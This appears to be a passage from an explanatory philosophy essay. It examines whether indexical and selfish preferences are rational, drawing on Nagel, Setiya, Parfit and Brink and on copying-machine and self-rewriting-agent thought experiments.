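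Nagel soon weakened the conclusion in a postscript to the book. He said the argument shows only that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral one, and he allowed that the agent-relative reasons may keep some force of their own. This leaves room for the kind of preference that upset Anna's plan when the machine copied her. Suppose the copy with the choice gives everyone's pleasure a weight of 1, because pleasure is good, and gives her own an extra weight of k, because it is hers. Keeping 1 unit is then worth 1 + k to her, and giving the other copy 2 units is worth 2. She accepts Nagel's weaker conclusion but still breaks the plan if k is more than 1.

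By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel had also decided that some agent-relative reasons have no agent-neutral counterpart. If you want to climb Kilimanjaro, you have a reason to climb it, but other people needn't have any reason to help you. Nagel also included reasons that come from special obligations, such as those to one's own children, and from traditional moral rules against acts like lying.

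Some indexical preferences aren't selfish. Someone who prefers not to tell lies herself may refuse to tell one lie even if it would stop her brother from telling two, whereas someone who just wants there to be fewer lies will tell it. A parent who wants *her* child to do well, without thinking that the child is more important than any other, also has an indexical preference. So a person who gave up every indexical preference would lose preferences like these as well as her selfish ones.

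Nagel (1986) argues in *Pleasure and Pain* that pain, by contrast, gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, and gives the sufferer a further reason of her own. If so, even after Christiano learns from the bell which city he is in, he has some reason to mind if the Paul in the other city stubs his toe, though he may mind more about his own toe.

Korsgaard raises a complication about adding up goods across people. On her preferred view, people create shared reasons by taking up one another's ends, and whatever is good is good *for* someone. Anna's happiness is good for her and her brother's is good for him, but the total is good for nobody, so it is natural to deny that the total is a value. The copying case fits this view surprisingly well. Before the copying, the total pleasure of the two copies is good for Anna, because she cares about both of them. Afterwards it is good for nobody in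 that way, and the argument that 2 is more than 1 no longer applies to the chooser.

### Knowing someone first-hand

Nagel's argument is about other people's reasons. In *Selfish Reasons*, Setiya (2015) asks instead whether the fact that something will happen to *me* gives me any special reason to care about it.

It certainly seems to. Guillot and O'Brien (2023), in *Self Matters*, describe a medical trial in which one of ten participants got a new diabetes drug and the others got a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. If you were in the trial, you would feel sorry for that person. If you then learned that you were that person, you would feel something quite different. (Guillot and O'Brien chose paralysis so that the reaction wouldn't depend on the way pain feels.)

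Setiya accepts that people react like this but denies that being me is what justifies it. Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. What enables you to think of yourself as "I" is a special kind of knowledge. You know what you believe, how your limbs are arranged and what you are intentionally doing without having to infer it or hear it from anyone.
2. If a certain relation to a thing enables you to think about it in a certain way, that relation must also explain why it makes sense to act on those thoughts as you do. For example, "My glass is here" makes it sensible to reach out because you think of a place as "here" by being next to it.
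3. Knowing about a person directly is no reason to care about her more than about anyone else.

It follows that thinking of someone as "I" doesn't give you a special reason to care about her.

Setiya still allows people to favour themselves. A person's humanity is enough to justify loving them but doesn't require it, and love involves caring about someone out of proportion. You may love yourself for the same reason you may love a friend. So even if the argument succeeds, the chooser needn't be wrong to keep her 1 unit. Each copy may love herself, much as two mothers may each love their own child. But neither copy can say that she deserves the extra concern *because* she is herself.

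Guillot and O'Brien object that love is optional in a way that self-concern isn't. A deeply depressed person may have no love for herself, but learning that she is the one who took the drug will still make a difference to her. Setiya could agree that it will, since a reaction that nobody can help having might still be unjustified.

### Acting as oneself

Guillot and O'Brien's main objection is to the first step. They say that you move yourself in a special way as well as knowing yourself in one, since whatever you change directly when you act is you. Setiya considers this and replies that moving yourself in this way makes you valuable to yourself only as a tool, so you would have reason to look after yourself as a carpenter looks after a saw.

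They argue that this reply misdescribes what acting is like. A woman with one paralysed hand might pick it up with her good hand and use it to press keyboard keys. She would be using the paralysed hand as a tool, but she doesn't use herself as a tool when she types normally. When she is deciding whether to type a letter, she doesn't consider herself one of several instruments that might do the job. She is the one who chooses the ends and judges the means. And anyone who values things must put some value on her own role in valuing them, since doing otherwise would be as absurd as an Olympic champion treasuring a gold medal while having no faith in the judges.

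Everyone has this reason to value themselves and can see that others have it too. But for each person it applies first to herself, because even her recognition that other people matter depends on her own judgement.

The medal example also suggests where the argument falls short. An athlete can trust the judges completely without caring whether the judges catch a cold on the way home. Likewise, trusting your own judgement doesn't amount to caring what happens to your body next year. Guillot and O'Brien grant that the reason they have found isn't specifically a reason to care about one's well-being, or to think that it matters more than other people's. They think it is rational to care about one's own well-being because it is one's own, but they leave most of the case for this to later work.

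They also take from the philosopher Richard Wollheim the idea that my future matters to me in a way that yours can't, though not necessarily more. You insure your own house and not your neighbour's, but that doesn't mean you would rather his burned down than yours. This makes self-concern easier to defend but less useful to the chooser. She has to rank 1 unit for herself against 2 units for the other copy, and she can't do that on the basis of a concern that is different but not greater.

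Guillot and O'Brien extend their account to the other two indexicals. An agent can act only now and only in the actual world, so they hold that what is happening now, and what is actually happening, also have a special claim on her. Future events matter because she can foresee that they will one day be present and that she will care about them then. In the copying case, Anna can likewise foresee that each copy will care about herself, which gives Anna a reason to care about both. Once the copies exist, each will have that sort of reason to care about herself but not about the other. So this defence of indexical concern, if it works, would justify the change that ruins Anna's plan.

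### Indexical beliefs without indexical ends

People can act only as themselves, in the present and in the actual world. This affects what they need to *know* in order to act, but it doesn't determine what they should ultimately want.

Suppose a lifeguard's only aim is that as few people as possible drown. To act on this aim, she must know that she is the lifeguard on this beach and that a swimmer is in trouble now. If she knew only that some lifeguard somewhere should dive in at 3.15, she would stay in her chair, like Perry's professor before he realised that it was noon. But her aim doesn't refer to her or the present. She ranks whole histories by the number of people who drown in them, so her utility function has the form U(w), while her beliefs are about centred worlds (w, t, i). Copies that follow UDT also use indexical information to pursue non-indexical aims when they read the numbers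 on their doors to find out which button to press.

Perry's argument that "I" and "now" are essential to action is therefore no defence of selfishness. Anyone who argues from the nature of agency to indexical ends must explain why the lifeguard's aim is defective, and it doesn't seem to be. At most, Guillot and O'Brien could say that she must also value herself as the one who judges that drowning is bad, but she can do that and still swim out.

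### Partial between people, neutral between times

Most defenders of self-interest don't favour the present. Adams (1989) quotes Parfit's statement of the self-interest theory, according to which nothing is more rational for a person to aim at, for its own sake, than "that his life go, for him, as well as possible", so his whole life counts. Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who made a careful case for this view, wrote that the future is to be regarded "neither less nor more than Now", except where times differ in certainty or in how much good one can get out of them.

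The theory is thus a hybrid. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, compares it with two simpler ones:

| Theory | Does it matter who gets a benefit? | Does it matter when? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralism | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Presentism | Yes | Yes |

Sidgwick argued that if an impartial person has to explain why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, an egoist should have to explain why she gives up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. Parfit turned this into an argument against egoism. To resist neutralism, the egoist says that a reason can have force for one person and not for others, but then it could equally have force at one time and not at others. To resist presentism, she says that when a benefit comes can't by itself affect how much it matters, but then who gets it shouldn't matter by itself either.

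The attack leaves open which way she should move. Nagel moved towards neutralism, arguing from concern for one's own future to concern for others. Parfit mainly developed the opposite possibility, the present-aim theory, on which you have most reason to do what best satisfies your present desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doesn't care now about a good pension but will later. Self-interest requires her to pay into one, but the present-aim theory doesn't.

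Her present desires needn't be selfish or short-sighted, however. The lifeguard does what the present-aim theory recommends when she dives in. "Present" refers to when she has the desire, which can be about anything. So a person could accept the theory and still wonder whether her desires ought to be indexical. According to *Parfit's P*, Parfit thought the best version of the theory was a "critical" one, which allows that some desires are irrational in themselves. On that version, we can still ask whether indexical desires are among the irrational ones.

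The comparison between people and times extends to possible worlds. If consistency requires Anna to treat "I" and "now" alike, it might require her to treat "actual" the same way. A complete neutralist would then keep giving weight to people in the worlds where Omega's coin landed heads, and most people who want to be impartial don't want to go that far. They can fairly reply that other people exist and next year will come, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody is living in the world where the coin landed heads. Lewis couldn't give this reply, because he believed that other possible worlds were as real as this one. Those who can give it can be neutral between all the people who ever exist without extending that neutrality to people who only might have existed.

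### Compensation

Sidgwick defended the hybrid by saying that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to see how this helps, because utilitarians don't deny the distinction. They know that people have separate memories and histories and still think everyone's happiness counts equally. Perhaps Sidgwick only meant to reject views like Schopenhauer's, on which all selves are really one, but egoism could be false even if there are many selves.

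Brink gives a reason the distinction might matter. When Anna goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, she is compensated for her sacrifice because she is also the one who benefits. When she makes a sacrifice for her brother, nothing compensates her unless he returns the favour. Robert Nozick had used the same idea against utilitarianism, saying that there is no larger social being for whom one person's loss and another's gain could balance out. So the egoist isn't being arbitrary when she treats time and people differently.

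A presentist will ask why healthy teeth for next year's Anna compensate today's Anna for the dentist's drill, any more than healthy teeth for her brother would. Brink replies that a stage of Anna lasting only a moment couldn't be compensated, since it would be gone before the benefit arrived. Longer stages could be, but they overlap, so any given moment belongs to indefinitely many of them and there is no clear answer to whether "the" stage that suffered was compensated. The natural unit to consider is therefore the whole person, and today's Anna can act on that person's behalf, as a government acts on behalf of a nation.

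This account works well for going to the dentist, but it is less helpful when a person is copied. If neither copy is identical to Anna, then strictly speaking neither copy's pleasure can compensate her for anything she gives up before the copying. But Brink allows in a note that psychological continuity may matter more than identity, as Parfit held. If continuity is enough for compensation, benefits to either copy can compensate Anna, but benefits to one copy can't compensate the other. Anna then has a principled reason to care about both copies, and each copy has a principled reason to care about herself, so the separateness of persons supports the reversal too.

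Parfit also used continuity and the related notion of connectedness to question whether an egoist must care equally about her whole life. Memories, intentions and character traits connect you strongly to yourself next week, and less strongly to yourself in forty years. Since this connection is one of your reasons to care about your future, Parfit thought you could rationally care less about the distant future. Brink comments that if the argument works, it should make this discount compulsory, because concern ought to be proportional to what justifies it.

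This discount tracks connectedness instead of time, but it can still make plans unstable. Suppose Anna's connection to herself is 0.8 after one year and 0.6 after two, and that it will fall in the same way from any later starting point. She can have 10 units of pleasure in one year or 13 in two. Today these are worth 8 and 7.8, so she plans to take the 10. After a year, they are worth 10 and 10.4, so she waits. She has become more patient as the reward approached, unlike in the $100 example, but she has still broken her plan. Parfit's discount would pass Strotz's test only if connectedness fell by a constant proportion each year.

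Parfit later took a more moderate position on self-interest in *Conflicting reasons* (2016). He held that moral reasons to be impartial decisively outweigh many self-interested reasons, but that the two kinds are only roughly comparable, and people often have good enough self-interested reasons to act in ways that make the world a little worse. The copy who must choose between 1 unit for herself and 2 for the other might then be free to do either. This view seems closer to what most people believe than neutralism or presentism does, but it makes her plan depend on which option she happens to pick.

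### A fact about Paul

Christiano doesn't think his special concern for his own future is based on any principle of rationality. It is "just a fact about Paul". A mind could care about all creatures equally, only about its own experiences, or about every nearby copy of itself, without necessarily making a mistake.

On this view, Anna can want things for herself without believing that she matters more than other people, so Nagel was mistaken to ask her to justify that belief. The view also explains why arguments about self-concern tend to end with each side reporting what seems obvious to it.

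One difficulty is that the relevant fact about Paul may be hard to determine. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* wonders whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people act on an unnoticed false assumption that other people's experiences aren't real in the way their own are. If selfishness rests on such an assumption, we can criticise it like any other mistake, and Nagel's talk of other people as "equally real" is directly relevant. The commenter also doubts that we can infer someone's "true values" from their thoughts and behaviour without making moral judgements of our own. Still, many people seem to believe sincerely that others are just as real as they are and to prefer, on reflection, that someone else's toe be stubbed rather than their own.

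Some philosophers argue that egoism's plausibility is no evidence for it, because our ancestors would have had more children if they believed they had special reason to look after themselves, whether or not it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that evolution should have favoured concern for one's relatives over pure egoism, and that most people do believe in the former. This reply defends egoism but leaves concern for relatives open to the same objection. The evolutionary explanation is a problem only for people who claim that self-concern is *correct*, so Christiano, who claims only to have it, can accept the explanation.

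### What an agent would do to itself

The argument from stability is meant to avoid these disputes about value. An agent with indexical preferences can foresee that its later selves will overturn its plans. If it could easily rewrite itself, it would switch to preferences that don't vary with its position. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore get rid of indexical preferences, which looks like a reason to count them as a defect.

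Not all indexical preferences are unstable. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate has indexical preferences but never goes back on a plan. The same is true of someone who cares equally about everyone who came out of the copying machine that morning. Neither would become more stable by having their preferences rewritten without indexicals.

When the argument applies, it establishes at most what the agent would want its *future* preferences to be. In early November, Anna would like her December self to prefer the $110. This wish comes from her November preferences, and the December Anna, who prefers the $100, doesn't share it. A devout mother might similarly wish that she could make her children's faith permanent. If she succeeded, the stability of their faith would not be evidence that it was true, nor would it give a child who had already left a reason to come back. Christiano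 makes the same point about the creature whose goals change at midnight. Anyone who accepts time-slice rationality, as DiGiovanni does, will say this about all of Anna's reversals.

The argument gives Anna no reason to doubt her *present* preferences either. She would rewrite herself to serve them, so if she is selfish at the time, she will make her selfishness permanent.

Removing the "I" from a preference makes it stable without making it less partial. Suppose that, well before anyone copies her, Anna replaces her wish for her own pleasure with a wish for the pleasure of the woman called Anna Weber, born in a certain town on a certain day. As long as she follows UDT, she will now keep to her plans, like Dai's agent with a built-in description of itself. She will also let a million strangers suffer to spare Anna Weber a stubbed toe. If her brother makes the corresponding change, both will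 be stable, and they will fight over every $100.

The new preference passes the formal test for an agent-neutral reason. "There is a reason for any agent to promote Anna Weber's happiness" contains nothing that refers to a different person for each agent, though it is plainly not what Nagel had in mind. The new preference is also more arbitrary than the selfishness it replaced. If you ask an ordinary egoist why she favours Anna Weber, she can say "Because I'm Anna Weber", and admit that you have the same reason to favour yourself. Anna can't give that answer after the rewrite, because she would go on favouring Anna Weber even if she discovered that she was somebody else. If Heimson, the madman who thinks he is Hume, rewrote his selfishness using the name he believes to be his, he would devote himself to Hume's interests instead of his own.

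The argument is more convincing as a prediction. Agents that can easily rewrite themselves will probably end up with preferences that don't shift with their position, whatever or whoever those preferences favour.

### Whether the narrowing was a mistake

A person might still ask whether it was a mistake for her concern to narrow. Dai asks this in *Where do selfish values come from?* about an imaginary agent that stops caring about anyone who hasn't shared its observations.

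Setiya's argument somewhat supports the idea that it was one. If knowing a person first-hand is no reason to start caring about her more, then having seen something that she hasn't is hardly a reason to stop caring about her. The copy in room 1 learns from the number on her door that she isn't the woman in room 2. It is hard to say what she has learned about the woman in room 2 that makes that woman's pleasure less important than it was the night before.

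The coin case is different because when Anna sees tails and stops considering the Anna who would have seen heads, she hasn't necessarily stopped caring about anybody. She may believe that no such person exists, just as the family who woke to rain didn't stop caring about people having a picnic in the sunshine. So a person could decide that it was a mistake to stop caring about her copy and other people without concluding that she should pay Omega. Dai's imaginary agent can't make this distinction because it treats everyone who hasn't shared its observations alike, whether or not they exist.

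Real people may have no such history to correct. Another commenter observes that you are connected only to your own nervous system, so it is puzzling that you care about pains you can't feel. Someone whose concern started out narrow has to rely on arguments like Nagel's and Setiya's, which would be just as strong if her preferences had never interfered with a plan. Dai concludes only that selfishness may raise as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.
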